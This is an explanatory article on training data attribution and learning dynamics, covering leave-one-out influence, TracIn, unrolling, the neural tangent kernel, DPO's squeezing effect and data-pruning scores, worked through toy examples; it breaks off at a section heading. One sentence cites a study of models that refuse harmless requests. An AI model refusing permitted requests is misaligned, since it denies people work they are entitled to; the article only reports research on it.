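# Learning dynamics and training data attribution: how individual examples shape a neural network

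## Training, examples and the question of attribution

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples caused a machine-learning model to behave as it does. For example, if a language model gives the wrong date for a treaty, or an image classifier labels a cat as a chair, someone may want to know which of the millions of documents or pictures in the training set are responsible. Decades ago, statisticians studied a similar question in regression by removing one data point and fitting the line again. Engineers now use attribution to find mislabelled or maliciously planted examples and to choose better training data. It is also relevant to disputes about copyright and paying the people who supply data.

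Learning dynamics is the study of how a network's parameters and predictions change from step to step during training. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) breaks this down to its smallest unit, which is how updating the model on one example changes its confidence on another. This matters for attribution because a training example affects the finished model only through the update steps that use it. Each of those steps changes the parameters, and the example's effect is whatever remains of those changes after all the later steps.

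### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes late a bus will be, and its prediction is a single adjustable number, θ. Adjustable numbers like θ are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The training data are three past delays: 8 minutes (A), 2 minutes (B) and 6 minutes (C). The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. Here it is half the squared error, ½(θ − y)², where y is the observed delay. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, here θ − y. It points in the direction that increases the loss, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

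Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats one operation. It draws a minibatch, usually a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss, and subtracts that gradient multiplied by a step size, the learning rate η:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × gradient

Suppose the bus model starts at θ = 0 and trains with η = 0.5 and minibatches of one, going through the data twice in the order A, B, C. Example A moves θ from 0 to 4, B moves it back to 3, and C raises it to 4.5. The second pass takes it to 6.25, 4.125 and 5.063. This sequence of values is the run's trajectory, and a saved copy of θ from any point along it is a checkpoint. If training continued with an ever smaller learning rate, θ would settle at 5.333, the average of the three delays, which minimizes the total loss.

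The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe its curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the bus model it equals 1 everywhere, so at a learning rate of 0.5 each step halves both the gap between θ and the current example's delay and any displacement left by an earlier example. With many parameters the Hessian is a matrix, and a displacement can shrink quickly in a sharply curved direction but hardly at all in a flat one.

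Language models are usually trained with AdamW, a variant of SGD that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Each step updates the parameters using m divided by the square root of v, and weight decay also shrinks them slightly towards zero. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for attribution, gives the averages as m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², where g is the gradient and the two β values set how slowly the influence of old gradients decays. An example therefore changes m and v as well as the parameters θ, and affects later steps through all three. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) accordingly treats the triple (θ, m, v) as the state that each step updates.

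### Several questions in one

An example's influence is the change in a chosen measurement when someone removes or reweights that example. The measurement is usually the loss on a query, which is the test input or behaviour we want to explain, but here we use the prediction itself because it is easier to follow. The arithmetic gives six different correct answers about what example A did to the bus model.

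| What changes | Prediction with A | Prediction without A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left out of the first pass only, all else replayed | 5.063 | 4.938 | −0.125 |
| A left out of the second pass only, all else replayed | 5.063 | 4.625 | −0.438 |
| A left out of both passes, same order | 5.063 | 4.375 | −0.688 |
| A's weight lowered slightly, the slope then extended to zero weight | 5.063 | 4.500 | −0.563 |
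| A removed, two passes, averaged over random orders | 5.250 | 3.750 | −1.500 |
| A removed, training continued to the lowest loss | 5.333 | 4.000 | −1.333 |

The classical definition of an example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example everywhere and training again. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates it with a cat picture labeled "chair". A network trained on the picture can learn to call that cat a chair, but a network trained without it would not. The difference between their predictions on the picture is the example's influence on itself, which researchers use as a memorization score. Retraining a large model once for every training example takes far too much computation.

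A narrower question is how an example affected one recorded run. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define trajectory-specific leave-one-out as the change in final loss when the run is repeated from the same initial parameters, with the same minibatches in the same order, but with the example dropped from a single update. Two identical examples can then receive different values. In the bus model, A's second appearance matters three and a half times as much as its first, because fewer steps follow to reduce its effect. This definition still leaves choices open when the optimizer carries information from one update to the next. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) replays a run with some updates skipped, advancing the learning-rate schedule through the gap but leaving the running average of gradients unchanged. Letting that average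 decay during the gap could give a slightly different number.

Researchers can also treat removal as the end point of gradually reducing an example's weight. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example a weight of 1 + ε, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = −1 is removal. They then estimate the effect of removal by extending the slope at ε = 0 to ε = −1. This slope is popular because gradient-based methods can estimate it without retraining. The best-known of these methods are influence functions, which usually work from the final parameters alone. But the slope is local, and for the bus model it predicts a change of −0.563, while full removal gives −0.688. Without A in the first pass, θ would be lower when A came round again, and A's second pull would be stronger, so full removal produces a larger change than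 the slope predicts.

Chance also affects training, which normally starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so the same dataset can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any attribution into two parts: the distance between the estimate and the average outcome, and the variance of outcomes around that average. No method can reduce the variance, because the data doesn't explain it. They conclude that ordinary attribution predicts how a new model would turn out on average, and they fix the initial parameters and the data order to study one particular model. In the table, removing A changes the result by 1.5 minutes on average over random orders but by only 0.688 in the recorded run, where A happened to come first in both passes and two later examples diluted its effect each time.

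An average can also hide an example's effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that an example may drastically change the distribution of outcomes over training runs without changing the mean. For instance, it could raise the outcome in half the runs and lower it by the same amount in the other half.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter beyond a toy example. They used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, because such a model has a single best solution. This let them compute each effect accurately and rule out rough approximations as the cause of any disagreement. They ranked training examples under different definitions of influence and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for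 unrelated ones. Ranking examples by the effect of one extra gradient step and by the effect of re-optimizing after a tiny increase in an example's weight gave almost unrelated orders (τ = 0.043). Rankings based on removal and on a very small increase in weight agreed almost perfectly (0.980), but agreement fell to 0.771 as the increase grew. So a one-step score that fails to match full retraining may still be an accurate estimate of the one-step effect. In a small convolutional network, the one-step and re-optimized rankings were also almost unrelated (0.058). Nobody can repeat this comparison on a large language model, because computing the exact effects is infeasible.

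The choice of measurement matters as much. In the same logistic regression, ranking examples by their effect on the query's loss and ranking them by their effect on its logit (the raw score for an answer before the model converts scores into probabilities) produced orderings that agreed with a τ of only 0.408. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on science questions after corrupting some of the answers. Attribution recovered the corrupted examples with detection scores between 0.64 and 0.94 when it measured effects on the answer's logit or its margin over the nearest rival. When it measured effects on the loss for the accompanying explanation, the scores were 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing.

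Papers often blur these distinctions, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position*. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add replacing one data mixture with another to the list, and warn against applying an estimate for one kind of change to another. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that when the learner's behaviour affects the data it receives next, removing an example can also alter the rest of the data stream, so a replay with the later data held fixed leaves out part of the effect.

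### Causes and supporting text

"Attribution" can also mean finding sources that support a model's output. If a chatbot gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an encyclopedia page with the same figure supports the answer, even if that page was never in the training set. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution, which is what citation tools provide. They reserve "contributive" for sources that caused the model to produce the output. Training data attribution looks for these causes, and a search for similar text cannot replace it.

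A page can state a fact without influencing the model, for instance because the model had already learned the fact elsewhere. Influential examples, in turn, may never state the fact. Matlin and colleagues cite fact-tracing work in which such examples supported an answer through general expectations about the people, places or relations involved. *ContextCite* (2024) draws the same distinction between supporting and influential text for documents in a model's prompt. If the model misreads a document, a search for supporting text may find nothing, while a causal method can still identify the misread passage, which is more useful for explaining the error.

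### Scoring an attribution method

A method meant to find causes should be able to predict what happens when those causes change. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) turned this into a standard test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores it assigns to the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the measured outcomes. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the true order.

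Adding a fourth delay, D, of 4 minutes to the bus data makes the lowest-loss prediction 5. An attribution method might score each example by how much removing it would lower that prediction, which gives +1 for A, −1 for B, +0.33 for C and −0.33 for D. We then train on four subsets of two examples, making one pass through each in alphabetical order and starting each time from θ = 0.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Result of training | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
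|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | +1.33 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 3.0 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C | −0.67 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| B, D | −1.33 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |

The method swaps the middle pair, which gives it an LDS of 0.8. It makes this error because its scores don't account for training order, and in this short run the later example of each pair counts twice as much as the earlier one. The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by ten would leave it at 0.8. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still predict the sizes of effects badly.

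A real test uses far more than four subsets. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models were enough for a stable estimate. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained on each up to 100 times with different random choices to average out chance, so one evaluation can take 10,000 training runs. That is impractical for large language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning a model on invented facts that were absent from its earlier training, so that only the documents defining each fact could have taught it. This test shows whether a method finds the right documents, but not how much the model would change without them.

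### Three ways to simulate training

All of these counterfactuals require some account of a training run that never happened, and researchers use "simulating" such a run to mean three different things. The first is retraining with the data changed, which gives the true answer to the chosen question but takes a full training run each time. The second is unrolling, which differentiates through a recorded run. It works back from the final measurement through the updates to compute how a small change in an example's weight would have altered the outcome. Bae and colleagues note that plain unrolling requires keeping every intermediate set of parameters in memory. The third is fitting a fast predictor to observations of past runs and using it to predict the results of new ones. Datamodels, an approach that Park and colleagues describe, predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training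 set, but may need tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models to fit well. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) fit a simulator of the training run itself.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations of a finished model. They look for circuits, which are sets of internal components that together produce a given behaviour, and confirm a circuit's role by intervening on it. Biderman and colleagues observe that most of this work describes what a model computes but not why training produced that computation.

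## What one training step does to other predictions

A step of SGD on one example changes parameters that the model also uses for every other prediction. For a single small step, the effect on a query takes one line of algebra. Let g(i) be the gradient of the loss on training example i and g(q) the gradient of the loss on the query, both at the current parameters. The step moves the parameters by −η × g(i). When the parameters move a short distance, the query loss changes by roughly its own gradient times that move, multiplied parameter by parameter and added up. That sum is a dot product, so

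change in query loss ≈ −η × (g(q) · g(i))

Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and the query gradient is (2, −0.5). A training example with gradient (1, 2) gives a dot product of 2 − 1 = 1, so a step on it lowers the query loss by about 0.1. An example with gradient (−1, 1) gives −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, so a step on it raises the query loss by about 0.25. The second step still reduces the loss on its own example, because the dot product of that example's gradient with itself is positive.

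The formula assumes the loss changes linearly, so it is accurate only for short steps. For example, the bus model might start at θ = 0 and take a step on the 8-minute delay, with a 6-minute delay as the query. At a learning rate of 0.5, the formula predicts that the query loss will fall by 24, which is impossible because the loss starts at 18 and can't go below zero. The true fall is 16. At a learning rate of 0.05, the predicted fall is 2.4 and the true fall is 2.32, so a step one-tenth as long has one-hundredth of the error.

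Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked the approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that classifies MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. However, they lowered the learning rates in their MNIST experiments to steady the training, which also makes the formula more accurate, and predictions can correlate well with the actual changes but still be the wrong size. With momentum or AdamW, earlier gradients also contribute to each update, so the formula has to multiply the query gradient by the whole update instead of −η × g(i). The formula gives only the effect immediately after the step, before later steps shrink or amplify it.

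### From losses to predictions

The same calculation works for predictions. Suppose the bus model has a second parameter that adds extra minutes on rainy days. A rainy-day prediction depends equally on both parameters, so its gradient is (1, 1), while a dry-day prediction has gradient (1, 0). If the model predicts 10 minutes too few for a rainy day and SGD takes a step on that day at a learning rate of 0.1, each parameter rises by 1. This raises rainy-day predictions by 2 minutes and dry-day predictions by 1, even though the step used only a rainy day.

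Those two amounts come from the dot products of the prediction gradients, which are 2 for two rainy days and 1 for a rainy day and a dry one. This table of dot products is the neural tangent kernel, which takes its name from the paper *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how strongly a step on one input moves the prediction on another:

change in query prediction ≈ −η × K(query, example) × (slope of the example's loss with respect to its prediction)

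A classifier outputs one logit per class, so K becomes a matrix that links each logit on the training example to each logit on the query.

In the bus model K never changes, because the gradients of the predictions depend only on the weather. In a neural network they also depend on the current parameters, so K changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, a result that *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates. For networks of ordinary size, *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) describes K as changing fast in the first phase of training and much more slowly after that. The similarity between two examples therefore depends on the model and on when in training it is measured.

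Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, go one stage further, from logits to log-probabilities, and split the effect of a step into three factors:

change in log-probabilities on the query ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the error on the training example, the model's probabilities minus the correct answer. It sets the direction and strength of the update. K determines how that update changes the query's logits. A converts those logit changes into changes in log-probability by subtracting their average, weighted by the query's current probabilities. The subtraction is needed because probabilities must add up to one.

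Suppose the training image is a handwritten 4 and the query is a similar-looking 9. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that K links each logit only to the same logit on the other image, and that η × K = 0.1.

| | "4" | "9" | Any other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities on the training image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| G (probabilities minus correct answer) | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Change in the query's logits | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
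| Probabilities on the query | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Change in the query's log-probabilities | +0.054 | −0.016 | +0.004 |

Training on one image of a 4 has made the model about 5% more likely to mislabel the other image as a 4. Ren and Sutherland saw this pattern build up over a whole training run on MNIST. Their network gave 4s extra probability of being 9s and vice versa, as it did with other similar-looking pairs such as 3 and 5. To add up the effects of many steps, they assume that an example's relative influence on different queries stays fairly stable during training, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel.

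A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the formula adds up the contributions from every token of the training answer. K then depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so the formula can describe how learning one answer affects another answer to the same question. Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples and tracked the probability of many different answers to 500 of the training prompts.

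The probability of the trained answer rose throughout. The probability of its rephrasings, which the model never trained on, rose at first and then fell. Ren and Sutherland explain this with G and K. Early on, the error is large, and training raises the probability of similar answers along with that of the trained one. Later the error shrinks, and the downward pressure on all other answers dominates. Scrambled versions of the trained answer support this explanation, because K should be tiny for them and their probability fell from the start.

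When the model had learned an answer to one question, the probability it gave that answer for a different question kept rising, whereas the probability of comparable answers from outside the training set eventually fell. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that some hallucinations come from this, with the model answering one question using material it learned for another.

### How preference tuning can lower both answers

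Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities relative to the gap in a reference model, usually the model before this stage. The objective doesn't require the preferred answer to stay likely. If its log-probability falls by 10 while that of the rejected answer falls by 70, the gap grows by 60 and the loss improves. Several groups had already noticed that both probabilities tend to fall in practice, which raises the question of which other outputs become more likely.

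Ren and Sutherland explain this with what they call the squeezing effect. A DPO step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. The downward push lowers the rejected answer's logit, but it also raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability. The example below shows only the downward push, applied to four possible answers with freely adjustable logits and a step size of 0.5.

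| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 0.900 | +0.450 | 0.935 |
| Preferred answer | 0.060 | +0.030 | 0.041 |
| Another answer | 0.030 | +0.015 | 0.020 |
| Rejected answer | 0.010 | −0.495 | 0.004 |

The preferred answer loses about a third of its probability even though its logit rises, because the logit of the most likely answer rises far more. The rejected answer's probability was only 0.01 to begin with, so nearly all the probability that the most likely answer gained came from answers that the training wasn't meant to suppress. The effect is worst when the rejected answer is already improbable, which is common when the answers in the dataset come from people or a different model. Ren and Sutherland think this partly explains why DPO tends to work better on answers that the model has just generated.

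The table leaves out the upward push. If both pushes acted on the same set of logits with equal strength, the parts that depend on existing probabilities would cancel, and the preferred answer would become more likely. Real answers are long and diverge after a few words, so the two pushes act on different predictions and spread through different kernels. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this complication. Their proof covers only the downward push in logistic regression, so the claim about language models depends on the experiments.

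In those experiments, the preferred answer, the rejected answer and all the rephrasings became less likely during DPO, while the gap between preferred and rejected kept growing. Ren and Sutherland also fed the model each preferred answer one token at a time and recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each step. The log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the trained answer only from −130 to −90. The lost probability had moved to tokens that were already the most likely, which may be why models sometimes start repeating themselves after long DPO training.

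They also tried to remedy this by fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO pushed them down. The probabilities of other answers then fell more slowly, and those of the model's top choices fell at the start of DPO instead of rising. With ChatGPT and Claude as judges, the modified model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The win rates are weaker evidence for squeezing than the probabilities are, because many rejected answers are reasonable and the extra fine-tuning may have helped simply by teaching the model more good answers.

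Later papers use this decomposition. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that handle both images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO automatically shrinks its updates once a pair is well separated, but often not enough for these answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and derives a score meant to flag harmful tokens before the update. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, but only to the first token of each reply because whole sequences are too complicated.

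### Adding up the steps with TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues turned the one-step calculation into an attribution method called TracIn. The ideal version needs no gradients at all. It measures the query loss before and after every step, and credits each fall or rise to the example that the step used:

ideal TracIn(i, q) = sum of [query loss before the step − query loss after it], over all steps that used i

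The credits for all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the query loss over training. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive totals proponents and those with negative totals opponents.

The practical version replaces the observed changes with gradient products at a few saved checkpoints:

checkpoint TracIn(i, q) = sum of [η × g(q) · g(i)], over the saved checkpoints

The original bus run, with its two passes through A, B and C, shows how much these can differ. The query is a new day with a 6-minute delay. The checkpoints come at the end of each pass, and the last column gives the result of leaving an example out of both passes.

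| Example | Ideal TracIn | Checkpoint TracIn | Rise in final query loss without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 minutes) | 17.09 | 4.00 | 0.88 |
| B (2 minutes) | −4.23 | −3.31 | −0.41 |
| C (6 minutes) | 4.69 | 1.56 | 2.09 |
| Total | 17.56 | 2.26 | |

Ideal TracIn assigns A nearly all the credit, but leaving out C hurts the prediction more than twice as much as leaving out A. A came first, when the prediction was 0 and almost any example would have improved it. Without A, the other examples would have produced most of the same improvement. Ideal TracIn doesn't account for this because it only measures what happened in the one run.

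Pruthi and colleagues see an advantage in how TracIn treats near-copies of an example. If a dataset contains several, deleting one may change nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives each copy almost no influence even though together they matter a great deal, whereas TracIn gives credit to every copy. That is a fair reason to want a different measure, but it also means that a TracIn score is not a forecast of what deletion would do.

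The ideal version is also impractical because the query must be known before training starts and each minibatch can contain only one example. With larger batches, there is no obvious way to divide an observed change in loss among the examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that training on one example at a time would be far too slow. Gradient products work with larger batches because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so each example's contribution can be calculated separately.

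The checkpoint version is a rougher approximation because it treats each example as if it were used at a saved checkpoint, ignoring the order of the data and how the parameters changed between checkpoints. In the table it accounts for only 2.26 of the 17.56 fall, because most of the improvement came before the first checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint matters too. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, since the gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened out. However, Pruthi and colleagues argue that ignoring the order can be a benefit, because the next run will shuffle the data differently anyway. Simfluence, the training-run simulator of Guu and colleagues, includes TracIn as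 a special case.

Dot products also favour examples with very large gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier criticism that such outliers get more credit than they deserve. Pruthi and colleagues ran into this problem when they listed influential examples for text and image classifiers. Training examples that the model got wrong appeared as strong proponents or opponents for many unrelated queries, so the team filtered them out.

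Large gradients do help find mislabelled data, though, and this was the main test of TracIn. Pruthi and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong class. They then ranked the training images by self-influence, using each image as its own query. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for either influence functions or representer points. All three methods used only the last layer of the network. The result shows that TracIn is good at finding unusual examples, but gives little evidence about whether it can predict the effect of one example on another.

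### Scoring examples without a query

When an example is its own query, the dot product is the squared length of its gradient. Paul and colleagues arrived at gradient length by a different route, while looking for examples they could delete without harming the model. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. So removing an example from a step can change the loss on any query by no more than

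η × (length of the query gradient) × (length of the example's gradient)

to first order. For a given query, only the last term differs between examples. Paul and colleagues therefore score each example by the length of its gradient, averaged over several training runs, and call the score GraNd.

A short gradient guarantees a small immediate effect, but a long one can also have a small effect. In the two-parameter example from the start of this section, the gradients (1, 2) and (−1, 1) have lengths of 2.24 and 1.41, which limit their effects on the query to 0.46 and 0.29. Their actual effects were 0.10 and 0.25, so ranking them by length puts them in the wrong order. Paul and colleagues note that the bound is loose in this way.

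Their second score, EL2N, is the average length of the error vector across training runs, and it takes less compute. The gradient on an example is the sum of the logit gradients, each weighted by the error on that class. If the logit gradients have similar lengths and are roughly at right angles to each other, the sum's length is proportional to the length of the error vector, so EL2N can leave out the logit gradients. For the handwritten 4 above, with errors of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, EL2N would be 0.51 in a single run. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) uses the same score and explains that 0 means a perfect prediction and √2 (about 1.41) means a confident wrong one.

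The error vector is also Ren and Sutherland's G. EL2N keeps only its size and drops A and K, the two factors that involve the query. It can therefore suggest which examples still change the model a lot, but not how they change its predictions.

In some cases, this was enough to decide which examples to delete. Paul and colleagues computed EL2N a few epochs into training, averaged it over ten networks, deleted the lowest-scoring examples and trained new networks on the rest. They could delete half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, with a drop of about 1% at most. Scores from one type of network also worked for another, which suggests that they reflect the data more than the particular model.

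An older score with a similar purpose is based on the whole training run. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts a forgetting event each time a network gets a training example wrong after getting it right the last time it came up. Once learned, 91.7% of MNIST examples were never forgotten, compared with 31.3% of CIFAR-10 examples. Training without the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 or 80% of MNIST gave the same accuracy as training on the full set. The counts were stable across random seeds, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. Random updates, made by shuffling the gradients, produced at most two forgetting events per example, so chance doesn't explain why some examples were forgotten frequently.

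The changes described by the one-step formula can add up to make a network forget an image. Between two appearances of the image, the network takes many steps on other images, and their combined effect is sometimes enough to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Toneva and colleagues showed that this depends on which images the steps use. They split CIFAR-10 images into a group that had never been forgotten and a group that had, and trained a network on the two alternately. The network lost very little accuracy on the unforgettable images while training on the forgettable ones, but it lost a lot of accuracy on the forgettable images while training on the unforgettable ones. It seems to learn most of what it needs for the easy, unforgettable images from the harder, forgettable ones, which would explain why the easy ones are safe to delete from the training set.

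Paul and colleagues also compared EL2N, GraNd and forgetting scores with memorization, an example's influence on itself, and found no correlation. An example can produce large errors and be forgotten repeatedly, even if removing it from training would not change the model's prediction on it much. This is a strong reason not to treat any of these scores as a low-compute substitute for leave-one-out influence.

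### Later tests of the pruning scores

The first version of the Data Diet paper wrongly reported that GraNd worked even before training, on networks with random parameters. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, couldn't reproduce this, and found that pruning by those scores was no better than pruning at random. In an untrained network, the error is about the same size for every image, so the length of the gradient mostly reflects the overall size of the pixel values. Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in a software library. A request for checkpoint 0 loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores had come from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have corrected the paper. Kirsch did reproduce the results for EL2N at epoch 20 and for GraNd once training was under way.

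These methods did worse on bigger datasets. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, tested ten pruning scores on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and found that most did poorly and the best ones needed a lot of computation. They also found, first in theory and then on CIFAR-10, that it is better to keep the hard examples when there is plenty of data, but the easy ones when there is little, because the model hasn't yet learned the basics. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, concentrate on heavy pruning, where 30% of the data or less remains. They found that random deletion beats most of the scoring methods at that level, and they give theoretical reasons why methods of this kind fail.

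Pruning can also be slow. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) found that standard pruning methods took longer than training on all the data, so they only save time if someone reuses the smaller dataset. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) notes that forgetting counts can't distinguish between the many images that have a count of zero.

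In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) retested forgetting and EL2N over the full range, from deleting nothing to deleting almost everything. They could again delete about 40% of their CIFAR-10 training set with little loss of accuracy, but at that point the scores beat random deletion by only about 2% in accuracy. They could delete that much mostly because the dataset was repetitive. When they deleted almost everything, random deletion gave higher accuracy than the scores did.

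Wrong labels caused a much bigger failure. A mislabelled image produces large errors and gets forgotten often, so it scores high on both measures and is pruned last. Toneva and colleagues had already found wrong labels among the most forgotten examples, and Paul and colleagues had got their best results when they also left out the few hundred images with the highest scores. When Freese and Theunissen added many wrong labels, accuracy collapsed as they pruned. Deleting the highest-scoring examples first solved the problem and at first even improved accuracy.

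Their explanation for the failure at the extreme end applies to any fixed ranking of examples. An easy image is dispensable as long as the dataset contains others like it. Once pruning has removed those, it may be the network's only remaining example of an ordinary cat, but it keeps the score it had when there were hundreds.

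## Following one example's effect to the end of training

TracIn credits an example with the effect its step had at the time, without following what later steps did to that effect. Unrolling follows it to the end of the run. To derive it for SGD, compare a recorded run with a replay that drops one example from step k, as in trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Just after that step, the parameters of the two runs differ by the update that the example would have made:

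shift after step k = (η / B) × g(i)

B is the number of examples in the minibatch. The sign is positive because the replay never subtracted this amount.

From then on, both runs train on identical minibatches, but they start each step from slightly different parameters and so compute slightly different gradients. For a small shift, the gradients differ by about H × shift, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that minibatch. Each run subtracts η times its own gradient, so

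new shift ≈ old shift − η × H × old shift = (I − ηH) × old shift

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. It represents the part of the shift that carries over, and ηH represents the correction made by the new step. Applying this at every remaining step, and then taking the dot product with the query gradient at the final parameters, gives the unrolled estimate:

change in final query loss without the example ≈ g(q) · (I − ηH at the last step) × … × (I − ηH at step k+1) × (η / B) × g(i)

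The term on the far right is the shift caused by leaving out the example. The factors in the middle shrink, stretch or turn that shift, one training step at a time. The query gradient on the left converts the resulting shift into a change in loss.

In the bus model, H is 1 and η is 0.5, so every factor is 0.5. Leaving A out of the first pass shifts θ by −4, and each of the five later steps halves that shift, leaving −0.125. Leaving A out of the second pass shifts θ by −1.75, and the two later steps reduce this to −0.438. Both results match the true values because the gradient in this model is linear in θ. Their sum is −0.563, the slope-based estimate from the table of six answers.

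Here is the unrolled estimate for each example, again with a 6-minute delay as the query.

| Example | Checkpoint TracIn | Unrolled estimate | Actual rise in query loss without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 minutes) | 4.00 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| B (2 minutes) | −3.31 | −1.05 | −0.41 |
| C (6 minutes) | 1.56 | 1.05 | 2.09 |

Unrolling correctly ranks C above A, which TracIn did not. C was used in the last step, so no later step could reduce its effect. Its estimates of the effect sizes are still wrong by a factor of about two, because removing one example out of three is a large change and the query loss is nonlinear over that distance.

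### Which effects last

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss is steep along one and nearly flat along the other. The learning rate is 0.1, and the model trains on an example once, with 100 steps remaining.

| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1 | 0.01 |
| Factor at each step | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Share of the shift left after 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0.90 |
| Steps needed to halve the shift | about 7 | about 690 |

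In the steep direction, a small shift in the parameter noticeably raises the loss on the other examples, so each later step pushes the parameter back. In the flat direction, the other examples hardly constrain the parameter, so the shift remains. An example's lasting effect is therefore mostly on what later data doesn't correct. When an example appears in training matters a great deal in steep directions, where only the most recent examples still have an effect, and much less in flat ones.

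Further training can change which part of an example's gradient matters. Suppose the example's gradient is (1, 1) and the query's is (5, 0.1), where the first component lies along a steep direction of the loss and the second along a flat one. Immediately after the training step that uses the example, leaving it out raises the query loss by about 0.51, and the steep direction accounts for 98% of that. After 100 more steps, the rise is only 0.009, nearly all of it from the flat direction.

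In a real network, the Hessian and its steep and flat directions change from step to step, so we can't compute the effect of 100 steps by raising one factor to the power of 100. Curvature can also be negative, which makes the factor larger than 1. With a curvature of −0.01 in this example, the factor is 1.001, which increases the shift by only about 10% over 100 steps but multiplies it by about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. The real difference between two runs would not usually keep growing like that, because the approximation holds only for small shifts.

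### SGD-influence

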